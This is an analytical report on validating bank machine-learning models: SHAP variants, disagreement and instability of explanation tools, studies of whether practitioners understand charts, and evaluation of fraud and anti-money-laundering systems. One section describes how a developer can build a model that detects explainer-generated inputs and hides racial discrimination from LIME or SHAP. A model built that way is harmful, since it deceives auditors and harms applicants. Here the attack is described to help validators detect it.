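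To calculate *v*(*S*), someone has to decide what to do about the features that are not in *S*. Standard SHAP, also called marginal or interventional, fills them in with values from other customers at random. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values from customers who match this one on the features already known. With two features, the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})]

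where ∅ is the empty group. Take the model 2*x*₁ and marginal SHAP. Knowing nothing gives an expected score of 0, knowing *x*₁ gives 2, knowing only *x*₂ gives 0, and knowing both gives 2. So φ₁ = ½(2) + ½(2) = 2, and the same calculation for *x*₂ gives 0. In the model *x*₁ + *x*₂, knowing either feature gives 1, so each gets a value of 1.

The agencies always agree, so with conditional SHAP, knowing that *x*₂ is 1 means knowing that *x*₁ is 1. Either feature alone therefore gives an expected score of 2 in both models, and each feature gets an attribution of ½(2) + ½(0) = 1. The table adds a third model, 12*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, which gives every customer the same score as the other two.

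| Model | Marginal SHAP (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Conditional SHAP (*x*₁, *x*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x*₁ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 12*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ | 12, −10 | 1, 1 |

Marginal SHAP describes the model's formula. A validator can conclude from the values 2 and 0 that the first model doesn't use the second agency's records and would still work without them. She can't conclude that those records contain no information about default. She also can't conclude from different charts that two models treat customers differently, since these three models have different charts but never differ in how they treat a customer.

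The third model's −10 looks alarming because it seems to mean that missed payments make a borrower safer. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives two highly correlated features opposite signs. In our example no customer benefits from the negative sign, but the validator has still found a weakness, one that conditional SHAP does not show. If the agencies' figures start to differ slightly, so that *x*₁ is 1.1 and *x*₂ is still 1, the third model's score rises from 2 to 3.2, while *x*₁ + *x*₂ rises only from 2 to 2.1.

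Conditional SHAP shows which features carry information about the score, whether or not the model uses them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a model of mortality that left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still attributed part of the model's predictions to the index, because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. This can help in looking for discrimination. If our bank's model leaves out sex, marginal SHAP will always give sex a value of zero, which is no evidence that the model is fair. A conditional value well away from zero would suggest that other features are proxies for sex.

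The same researchers tried marginal and conditional SHAP on a logistic regression of LendingClub loans. They used each method to rank every applicant's features, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the estimated risk much more than following the conditional one. They recommended marginal SHAP for explaining a lender's decision and conditional SHAP for learning about the world, such as which genes affect the response to a drug.

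Marginal SHAP is simple, but it involves scoring unrealistic customers, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Conditional SHAP avoids them but requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. The time needed for an exact calculation also at least doubles with each added feature, and 50 features form about a quadrillion groups of features. Causal versions of SHAP need a diagram of which features cause which, and a bank would have to justify every causal link in it.

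### The Bank of England staff experiment

In 2019, Jung and Bracke were fairly hopeful about these tools. Their simple and complex mortgage models had mostly the same main drivers, and they expected the techniques to improve, though they thought explanations would always be approximate. In June 2026, two members of the Bank of England's model review division got much less encouraging results from a test they published on the Bank's staff blog, where writers give their own views.

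In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino created two artificial datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and the other with correlated features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the researchers knew how much each feature mattered. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and applied all four explainability tools to each. Then they compared the tools' rankings of the features with the true ranking, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

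They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. With independent features, rho was close to 1. With correlated features, the median was mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the tool and the model, and rho was negative in some runs. In a list of ten features, swapping the first and fifth gives a rho of about 0.8, while swapping the first with the eighth and the second with the fifth gives about 0.3. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten, and features of little or no importance replaced important ones.

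The median correlation was about 0.20 in absolute size, and a smaller number were much stronger, a pattern the researchers say is typical of credit data. They tested only this one pattern, so it is hard to tell whether the many weak correlations or the few strong ones caused the problem.

The data were also synthetic and the true relationship was linear. Cickovic and Serafino argue that if the tools do poorly on a problem this simple, there is reason to doubt them on harder ones. That is partly fair, but they compared the tools' output with the formula that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. Suppose the true formula is *x*₁ + *x*₂, the two features are nearly identical, and the fitted model is 2*x*₁. Marginal SHAP gives 2 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, which describes the model correctly but fails the test. The low scores could therefore come from the tools, the models or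 both.

When missed payments top a SHAP chart, the experiment is strong evidence against concluding that they are the main cause of default, but weaker evidence against concluding that the model relies mainly on them. A validator can test the tool on the second kind of conclusion by fitting a linear regression to the bank's own data, with all the features on the same scale, and seeing whether the tool's ranking matches the fitted coefficients. If it doesn't match even for this simple model, she has little reason to trust it on the boosted trees.

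Cickovic and Serafino suggest explaining groups of related features instead of single ones. In our three models, the marginal values for the two agencies' records always add up to 2, so a chart with one bar for "missed payments" would be the same for all of them. Grouping also helps with permutation importance. If a model spreads its weight evenly over ten identical features, shuffling one of them raises the squared error by only a hundredth as much as it would if that feature carried all the weight. A validator who checks the features one at a time might conclude that missed payments hardly matter, but shuffling all ten together would correct that. The drawback of grouping is that the single bar for the third model would hide the 12 and the −10. The two researchers also admit that, with many correlated features, choosing the groups can become a research project in itself.

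They also suggest "what if" testing, in which the validator makes realistic changes to the inputs and looks at the result. She might raise the loan from £10,000 to £12,000 and the monthly repayment to match. Or she might have an applicant lose his job, so that his income, employment status and available funds all change together. If his estimated risk then falls from 8 to 7 per cent, something is wrong, and she can see that without a ranking of features. But she will find only the problems she thinks to look for, so the testing takes more knowledge of lending than running SHAP does.

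### How often do the tools disagree?

An early study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants than about criminal defendants with only seven features, and at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. Four of the six methods require a model's output to change smoothly with its inputs, so they don't suit boosted trees, whose output changes in steps. For our bank, the relevant comparison is between the other two, LIME and SHAP.

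FinRegLab, an American non-profit, made that comparison on lending models with researchers at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) examined 3,000 applicants whom a model would have refused because their estimated default risk was above 10 per cent. The researchers asked five companies to name the four features that contributed most to each refusal, and added four entries of their own using open-source versions of the tools. Six of the nine entries used SHAP and three used LIME.

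The first test looked for another applicant with similar values on those four features. If the features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the second applicant too. The second test changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and counted how many refusals became approvals. The table gives average results for the complex models, which used hundreds of features. The second-to-last column shows how many of the four features a pair of tools had in common, and the last column shows the overlap after the researchers sorted the features into 14 categories.

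| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants accepted | Refusals that became approvals | Features in common | In common after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| SHAP, all versions | 9% | 11% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| At random | 33% | 2% | – | – |

LIME did barely better than choosing features at random. It did much better on a logistic regression, perhaps because that is already close to the linear formula that LIME fits. The best SHAP entries chose the features with the largest positive values, which were the ones that most raised the applicant's risk. The other SHAP entries ignored the sign, so their lists could include a high income that had counted in the applicant's favour. A validator who doesn't know about this small difference in the code won't think to ask about it.

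Changing the four features on even the best list turned only 15 per cent of refusals into approvals, partly because some applicants were far above the limit. In a separate exercise on whole models, some tools explained a good part of how predictions changed in a later period, which would be useful for monitoring, but others did no better than random choice.

Nobody knew the right answers in these tests, so the researchers could compare the tools only with one another and with random or correlated features. They also describe their models as less refined than those that lenders use. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the project.

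Some explanations differ because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method of this kind depends on assumptions and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. One item, the comparison group, can easily go unstated. With the scorecard coefficient of 0.4, an applicant who has missed one payment gets +0.2 compared with all applicants, who have missed 0.5 on average. Compared with refused applicants, who might have missed 1.5 on average, she gets −0.2. Both values are correct, but a validator who doesn't know which group the developers used can't interpret either.

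### Retraining the model can change the ranking

A single tool can also rank features differently after the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate one another, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, remain stable under retraining and put every feature in order.

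Suppose one training run produces the model 2*x*₁ and another, from a different random starting point, produces 2*x*₂. A faithful ranking must put *x*₁ first for one model and *x*₂ first for the other, so it is not stable. To be stable, a ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or declare a tie. The researchers give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, each might rank first about half the time. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

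The top features in a ranking can be stable if no other feature closely duplicates them. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four. But one repayment status feature took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. A validator who sees a feature in 30th place should probably give that rank little weight.

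Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the share of reversals to below 1 per cent and produces ties between interchangeable features. *RoSHAP* (2026) goes further by analysing the whole spread of values across repeated samples. Both methods show which drivers the data support in general. However, the bank will use only one of the retrained models to decide on loans, and the average may describe that one badly. The validator needs to know if that model relies entirely on one agency's records, even if the others do not.

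### Models built to fool the tools

LIME and marginal SHAP generate many artificial applications and have the model score them, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2020, and *SHLIME* (2025) tries to counter it. The developer first trains a detector to distinguish real rows of data from artificial ones. The model then applies a biased rule to rows that look real, such as refusing applicants because of their race, and a harmless rule based on something else to rows that look artificial. The tool's results mostly reflect the harmless rule, so they show race having little influence even though the model discriminates against real applicants.

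A bank's own developers would normally have little reason to do this. A vendor that sells a model without showing the code might have more reason to, and would be harder to catch. But the same problem can also arise by accident, because training does not control how boosted trees behave on impossible applications. The Prudential Regulation Authority has also warned banks about the limits of explainability tools.

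A validator with access to the code can look for a detector. Without the code, she can still score several thousand real applications, unaltered, and compare the approval rates and later defaults of different groups. The detector can't help the developer in this test, because every row is real.

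## Do validators understand the explanations they rely on?

The 13 banks that the ECB questioned in 2025 were mostly confident that they could explain their AI models. Supervisors spent three to four hours with each bank between May and August, discussing credit scoring and fraud detection. The main record is a set of slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025). *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), written by four of the supervisors, adds some observations.

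Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. They had built most of these models themselves, usually from decision trees, and none let a model keep learning once it was in use. Most of the banks used explainability tools to monitor their models' performance. Some had outside experts work out how much each feature contributed to the output, though a bank that does this still needs someone who can tell whether the analysis is right.

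For credit scoring, six banks called their models fully explainable, three partially explainable and none unexplainable. For fraud detection, the counts were eight fully explainable, one partially explainable and two unexplainable. The fraud counts add up to 11, although only ten banks used AI for fraud detection, so they support only the rough conclusion that most banks called their fraud models fully explainable.

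The ECB also found that banks had no common understanding of "fully explainable", and that some could name the main drivers of a result but could not describe the detailed decision process. One bank might call a model explainable because it can print SHAP values for any refused applicant, while another might mean that its staff can follow the whole calculation. In an earlier study, *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisors and found that banks and supervisors disagreed about how much an explanation should cover.

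Few banks had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures in case the AI failed. The banks relied instead on their ordinary model risk controls, and nine of the 13 had put AI risk entirely under their existing risk function. Singh and colleagues write that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some models reach their results, and that second- and third-line oversight may need further development.

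All of this comes from what the banks told their supervisors, and the ECB did not treat it as a supervisory assessment. Singh and colleagues also warn against generalising from such a small sample. A bank that says it can explain its model may have only one developer who can, and the workshops did not test whether the bank's validators could read a SHAP chart.

### Approval can depend on having an explanation

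For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people in finance in 2025, including executives, developers and regulators. A consultant who certifies AI systems told them that without explainability "you would just not get the approval". Several others said that colleagues found the usual tools hard to follow. One data scientist had shown SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients, and the team could not understand them. The data scientist then sorted the features by hand into three groups, for linear, inverse and complex effects. The groups are easier to read than the plots, but they leave out the detail about complex effects that a validator would most want.

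Another interviewee used a language model to turn SHAP values into plain sentences. A third warned that such sentences may have little to do with the actual inputs and need constant manual checking. The person who checks them still has to be able to read SHAP values.

Interviews like these are better evidence of what people believe than of what banks do. Two participants said that the ECB and the EBA do not allow neural networks or complex boosting in decision-making, yet banks at the ECB's workshops were using gradient boosting to detect fraud.

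### What people notice in the charts

Researchers have tested understanding more directly by planting faults in a dataset and counting how many people notice them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this kind with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The data came from the 1994 American census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP on boosted trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is inherently interpretable because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

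To create one fault, the researchers changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This put a spike in the age chart at 38. Only four of the 11 participants remarked on it, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

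In a master's thesis at Delft, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the exercise with ten practitioners at ING, a Dutch bank. The data were records of home-equity borrowers, which makes this the closest of the studies to our bank's case. This time the spike was in the average age of a borrower's credit accounts.

| Planted fault | Noticed at the technology company | Noticed at ING |
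|---|---|---|
| Average filled in for missing values, causing a spike | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| One feature included twice under different names | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| A number cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| One category split into three by inconsistent naming | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |

The difference on the spike is too large to be easily explained by chance. Bank staff may be more suspicious of odd data, or the spike may have been easier to see in the second dataset. The other three faults are less obvious on a chart, and most people in both groups missed them.

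Baghele found that five of the ten participants at ING noticed something strange but did not pursue it. One asked why the line jumped, then gave the top score of 7 both for confidence in understanding the explanation and for confidence that it was reasonable. Another wondered whether two features were the same, which they were, but then described a different effect for each. The sessions lasted about an hour, far less than a real validation, so some of these people might have followed up their doubts at work. They were also reluctant to deploy the model, rating their willingness at 2.85 out of 7 on average, partly because they thought it was inaccurate.

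Kaur and colleagues followed their first test with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but was not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for use. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the score on the chart that explained a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent the score on the chart of overall importance. About half did not understand the charts at all. Respondents with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

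A later experiment suggests that ready-made charts can make understanding worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, divided 119 practitioners into five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a model and its data. One group had a boosted-tree model and had to find or write the code for any explanation they wanted. The other four groups had SHAP charts, GAM charts, or an interactive dashboard from Microsoft or Google. The group without ready-made explanations got 59 per cent right, and the other four got between 41 and 44 per cent.

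Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone who guessed at random would average 40 per cent. But the people with charts often chose a wrong answer that looked obvious on the chart, rather than guessing. They spent three to five minutes on the questions, on average, while the group without charts spent almost 20.

Members of that group could ask for hints, some of which contained an explanation chart. The experiment therefore compares people who were given an explanation with people who had to work for one, and the work may be what helped. Experience made little difference this time, and people who doubted their own answers tended to be more accurate. Everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did, and the researchers acknowledge that rewarding good answers might have improved the results.

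No published study appears to have tested bank validators as a group. One of the four people Baghele interviewed before the ING test mentioned validating models, but the thesis does not report on validators separately. Validators might well do better than the people in these experiments, because their job is to find faults, they have weeks to do it, and they know that a customer's accounts should not cluster at 78 months. But the participants worked with machine learning, whereas many validators trained on scorecards and may know less about what a SHAP value is. There is no good reason to assume either that validators get 42 per cent of such questions right or that they read the charts correctly.

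### A chart for the file

These results support the more worrying argument that a tool can hide a competence gap. Suppose our bank requires every validation report to explain the model. Before the bank had SHAP, a scorecard specialist who didn't understand boosted trees had to leave that section empty or admit that she couldn't assess the model. Her manager then knew to train her or find somebody else. Now she can use SHAP to produce a plausible chart in a few minutes, and the report looks complete.

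A validator who does not understand SHAP can still use it to produce the same chart that an expert would have put in the file, whether the model is good or bad. The chart that the approval committee and the internal auditors see is therefore no evidence of the validator's competence, though an auditor with a checklist can easily treat it as such.

The problem is worse when the reviewer sees only charts that someone else chose. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Many such explanations are usually defensible, so a provider can pick the most flattering one, and an outsider who sees only that explanation can rarely tell. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that people without access to the model can never guarantee that the model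 deserves trust. A validator can rerun the explanation tool with her own settings if she has the model. An auditor who has only her report can't do this, and neither can a bank whose vendor supplies explanations but no way to score new applications.

Giving validators more charts does not necessarily help. *AI innovation with accountability* (2025), a column in Financial Investigator, advises validators to run several tools on a model and says that this ensures the model is trustworthy. Comparing tools is sensible, but they can agree and still be wrong, because most of them have the model score applications that no customer would submit. A validator who misreads charts can also misread the extra ones.

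The argument is still an inference. The experiments show that people accept charts they don't understand, but none followed a validation report through to approval or showed that a bank had put off training or hiring because its reports looked complete.

### Do the tools at least catch gross errors?

Defenders of the tools can argue that an imperfect test is better than none. A column that leaks the outcome, such as the amount later recovered from defaulters, should still appear at the top of the chart. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* found that the top ranks also tend to stay the same when a model is retrained. A serious leak should therefore show up reliably.

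This is largely right, and nine out of ten people at ING did see the spike, but somebody still has to recognise the error. A leaked column may have a name like "AMT_REC_2", which means nothing to a validator who doesn't ask what it contains. An effect in the wrong direction is harder to recognise, because even on a chart that shows direction, a surprising effect may be real. In the model that the business team could not follow, having a personal loan but no credit card was unexpectedly a negative predictor. A chart can draw attention to such an effect, but only someone who knows the customers can decide whether it is a fault.

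How much a clean review should reassure a bank depends on how often its validators notice faults. Suppose ten of a bank's 100 models contain a fault that shows on a chart, and validators never raise false alarms. If they notice nine faults in ten, as the ING staff did with the spike, 91 models pass and one of those (1.1 per cent) is faulty. If they notice four in 11, as at the technology company, about 6.6 per cent of the models that pass are faulty. If they notice one in ten, as the ING staff did with the split category, 9.1 per cent are faulty, only slightly below the 10 per cent before the review.

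The tool is worth running in all three cases, because it finds some faults and takes little effort. It does harm if the bank is equally reassured by a chart that shows no faults in each case and skips tests that depend less on reading charts, such as raising the income on 1,000 real applications or comparing estimates with later defaults.

A bank could find out which case it is in by planting faults in a model and giving the model to its own validators. Baghele's sessions took about an hour per person. An even quicker test would be to swap the feature names on a SHAP chart, as Kaur and colleagues did in their survey, and see which validators object.

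## Why are fraud and anti-money-laundering models a different problem?

Our bank can eventually check its credit model against every loan it makes, because the borrower either repays or defaults. It can check a fraud model in a similar way, but many of the results come late, and fraudsters change their methods in the meantime. It mostly can't check a money-laundering model this way, because it learns something about the customers it investigates and almost nothing about the rest. A validator who is good at outcomes analysis may therefore have very few outcomes to analyse.

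### One fraud in a thousand payments

Suppose our bank handles 1,000,000 card payments a week and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. That rate is plausible, since *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that fraud makes up less than 1 per cent of transactions. The bank's model catches 80 per cent of the frauds and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the genuine payments. It produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 7.4 per cent of the 10,790 alerts are correct.

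The model classifies 98.98 per cent of payments correctly. A model that never flags anything would classify 99.9 per cent correctly, missing only the 1,000 frauds. A validator who compared the two on accuracy would therefore choose the model that detects no fraud.

A credit specialist would probably compare models by AUC instead, but AUC can also mislead. The table compares the bank's model (A) with an alternative (B). For simplicity, it assumes the share of frauds caught rises in a straight line between the false-alarm rates shown.

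| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, with false alarms on 1% of genuine payments | 800 | 400 |
| Share of those alerts that are right | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Frauds caught, with false alarms on 10% of genuine payments | 818 | 990 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.960 |

Model B has a much higher AUC and would be the better choice for a bank that could check 100,000 alerts a week. But if our bank's investigators can check only 11,000, model A catches twice as many frauds. AUC measures the whole ranking, but the investigators see only the top 1 per cent. This matters less in lending, where the bank decides on every applicant and the cut-off is far from the extreme end of the ranking.

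A validator who has only worked on credit can therefore approve the wrong model even when her calculations are correct. She needs to find out how many alerts the investigators can handle, then compare the models at that number of alerts on precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of frauds caught).

### Late labels and opponents who adapt

To calculate recall, the validator needs labels, which record whether each payment was fraudulent. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long labels took to arrive in a real detection system. Only 1 per cent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 per cent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

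The delay can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that after one day our investigators have confirmed all 800 of the model's correct alerts, but only 30 per cent of the customers affected by the other 200 frauds have complained. The bank then knows about 860 frauds, and the model seems to have caught 93 per cent of them. Measured recall falls to 80 per cent once all the affected customers have complained. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the estimate is biased when the delay depends on the model's own decisions, as it does here, and merely out of date when the delay is unrelated to the model or the label.

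Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. By then the fraudsters may have changed their methods. Someone with 500 stolen card numbers can try different amounts and shops until the payments go through, whereas a borrower who exaggerates his income gets few chances to see what works.

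The usual monitoring is unlikely to notice this. Many banks use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current share of payments in each band of a feature, *a*, with the share at launch, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose each price band holds 10 per cent of the bank's payments, and the fraudsters move all 1,000 of theirs from one band to another. The shares become 9.9 and 10.1 per cent, and the population stability index (PSI) is about 0.00002. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual level for concern, which is 10,000 times higher. The monitoring report therefore looks the same as last month's, even though every fraudster has changed tactics.

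Solozobov also tested a combination of monitoring signals on about 590,000 card transactions, after adding artificial changes and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the inputs. They did not detect a change that affected only which payments were fraudulent, and no method could have done so without labels. A validator should therefore ask how quickly the bank gets labels for at least some payments, including payments that the model did not flag.

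Fraud teams have some advantages. At the ECB's workshops, banks described models that raise alerts in real time for expert investigators to follow up, which provides some labels quickly. The banks also reported lower fraud losses and fewer false alarms. And most victims of card fraud eventually notice the missing money and tell the bank.

### What a bank never finds out about money laundering

No one reports successful money laundering to the bank. A monitoring system raises an alert, an investigator reviews it, and if the activity looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The bank rarely learns the outcome, as *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) points out, and a government investigation can take months.

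The label "suspicious" therefore records an investigator's opinion. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that investigators who see many false alarms may report some customers out of caution and wrongly close cases that involve real laundering. Customers who never set off an alert have no label. Lenders also lack outcomes for the applicants they refused, but in money-laundering detection the outcome is missing for almost every customer.

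Suppose our bank monitors 1,000,000 customers. The system raises alerts on 10,000 of them, and investigators confirm 500 as suspicious. Precision is 5 per cent, which is not unusually low. Google Cloud (2023), which sells a replacement for rule-based systems, says about 98 per cent of such systems' alerts never lead to a report. Recall is unknown because investigators have not looked at the other 990,000 customers.

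The validator can estimate it with a below-threshold sample. She picks 2,000 of the 990,000 at random and has investigators review them as if the system had raised an alert. They find two suspicious customers, a rate of 0.1 per cent. Her best estimates are:

missed cases = 990,000 × 2/2,000 = 990

share caught = 500/(500 + 990) ≈ 34 per cent

But two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.012 to 0.36 per cent, or between 120 and 3,600 missed cases. The system may therefore be catching anywhere from 12 to 81 per cent of suspicious customers.

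A sample with no suspicious customers would not be very reassuring either. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper 95 per cent limit for the rate is about 3/*n*. For 2,000 customers that is 0.15 per cent, or up to 1,485 missed cases, so the system could be missing three quarters of all suspicious customers. A validator who doesn't know this could easily write that testing had found no missed activity.

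A larger sample narrows the interval but takes much more work. If the validator reviewed 20,000 customers and found 20, the interval would narrow to between 25 and 45 per cent. At half an hour per customer, that is 10,000 hours of work instead of 1,000. The investigators would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly call one innocent customer in 1,000 suspicious, they will on average report two suspicious customers in a sample of 2,000, even if the system has missed nobody.

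A less laborious version samples only cases just below the alert cut-off, where missed cases are more likely. U.S. Bank did this from 2007, and the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, describes the method. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, reports that for four of the monitoring rules, between 30 and 80 per cent of the sampled cases led to a suspicious activity report over the year to November 2011. With rates that high, even a small sample is enough to show that the cut-offs were wrong. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012 because it did not have enough investigators to work more alerts, and the authorities later penalised it.

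This kind of sample shows whether to lower the cut-off, but not how many cases the system misses altogether, because a launderer whose behaviour the system classes as completely ordinary will fall far below the cut-off.

A model can have high precision but very low recall. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) used synthetic data, so every case of laundering was known. Its best single model was right about 64 of its 72 alerts, or 89 per cent. However, the model's average precision over all levels of recall was only 0.047, which implies that those 64 were at most about 6 per cent of the cases. A real bank could not calculate that second percentage, because it would not know how many cases it had missed.

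### What HSBC has reported

HSBC has replaced rules with machine learning as its main way of detecting money laundering. *HSBC* (Katkov, 2023), a profile for the research firm Celent, describes a system the bank developed with Google Cloud. It went live in Britain in the second half of 2021, and in Mexico and Singapore a year later. Every month it analyses two years of British data, covering 8 billion transactions and 63 million accounts. This takes a few days, compared with about a month for the old system.

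The best-known results come from HSBC. In *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, an article on Google Cloud's website, May (2023), one of the bank's heads of financial crime, reported that the new system produced 60 per cent fewer alerts than the old one while finding about twice as much suspicious activity in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking. In 2025 HSBC's head of financial crime risk models told a conference that the bank was finding more than twice as many reportable cases as under the old rules, and four times faster, according to O'Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*. HSBC says it now monitors about 980 million transactions a month and filed nearly 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025.

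If our bank got the lower of May's results, it would have 4,000 alerts instead of 10,000, and 1,000 confirmed cases instead of 500. Precision would rise from 5 to 25 per cent, and investigators would have 6,000 fewer alerts to review.

The result would also show that there were at least 1,000 suspicious customers, so the old rules were catching at most half of them and the optimistic end of the validator's interval was wrong. But she still wouldn't know how many the new system misses. It would be catching 67 per cent if the true total is 1,490, but only 24 per cent if it is about 4,100.

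All of this assumes that nothing else changed. May's figures compare the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before, adjusted for seasonality and the initial backlog. The year before the British launch fell during the pandemic, when customers and criminals may have behaved unusually. Investigators who receive more detailed alerts may be more willing to call a customer suspicious. HSBC and Google have an interest in the system's success. Neither May's article nor Katkov's profile includes an estimate of missed cases.

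HSBC tests the new system in each country and requires it to outperform the old one before going live. A validator would want to know how HSBC defines "outperform". Running both systems on the same customers over the same months would be fairer than comparing results before and after the switch, particularly if investigators reviewed the cases without knowing which system had raised them.

### Are these systems models at all?

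American banks argued for years that much of this software was not a model, and so did not need model validation. SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Bank examiners often applied this definition to monitoring systems too. Bankers complained that this was burdensome and delayed improvements. *U.S. federal banking agencies issue statement and RFI on model risk management*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, interprets the agencies' statement and request for information as a response to those complaints.

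In April 2021 the three banking agencies issued the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (Federal Reserve SR 21-8). It left each bank to decide whether a system was a model. A simple tool that flags cash transactions above a fixed amount probably was not. The agencies accepted that monitoring systems might need different tests from other models because banks often lack information about outcomes. They still described independent validation of a monitoring system's methodology and effectiveness as part of prudent risk management, but stressed that the statement created no new requirements.

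The agencies asked for comments at the same time, and the replies showed little agreement. The American Bankers Association (2021) argued that an alert is not a quantitative estimate, since it does not predict anything or give a probability. It also said examiners were inconsistent. One bank's examiners had decided that its customer risk ratings were not a model, but that its screening of names against sanctions lists was. Another bank's examiners expected it to validate every one of its roughly 60 monitoring rules.

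The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, called outcomes analysis a "poor fit" because a bank cannot identify every case it should have reported. It also saw little use for challenger models, second models built for comparison, because if the two systems flagged different customers, the bank would have to decide which was "more right".

These difficulties are real, but investigators can partly solve the second by reviewing a sample of the customers on whom the systems disagree. The argument about alerts is also weaker than it seems. A rule that flags transfers above $8,000 makes no prediction, but whoever chose that threshold presumably thought that most suspicious transfers were larger. U.S. Bank's samples showed that such assumptions about data can be wrong. The Bank Policy Institute itself accepted that the guidance was more applicable to systems that make predictions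 or rely on complex statistics, which would include most machine learning.

The banks had a stronger case on speed. The American Bankers Association said sanctions screening may need changes every day, and that some banks delayed or abandoned changes because they weren't sure whether they would need a new validation. One regional bank, however, said its validators kept up without causing delays. The association also complained of "checkers checking checkers", and said none of the bankers it consulted knew of a case where the extra review had found a problem. That could mean the systems were sound, or that the reviewers didn't know how to find the flaws.

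The Federal Reserve withdrew SR 21-8 after five years, on 17 April 2026, together with SR 11-7, when the agencies issued their revised guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use.

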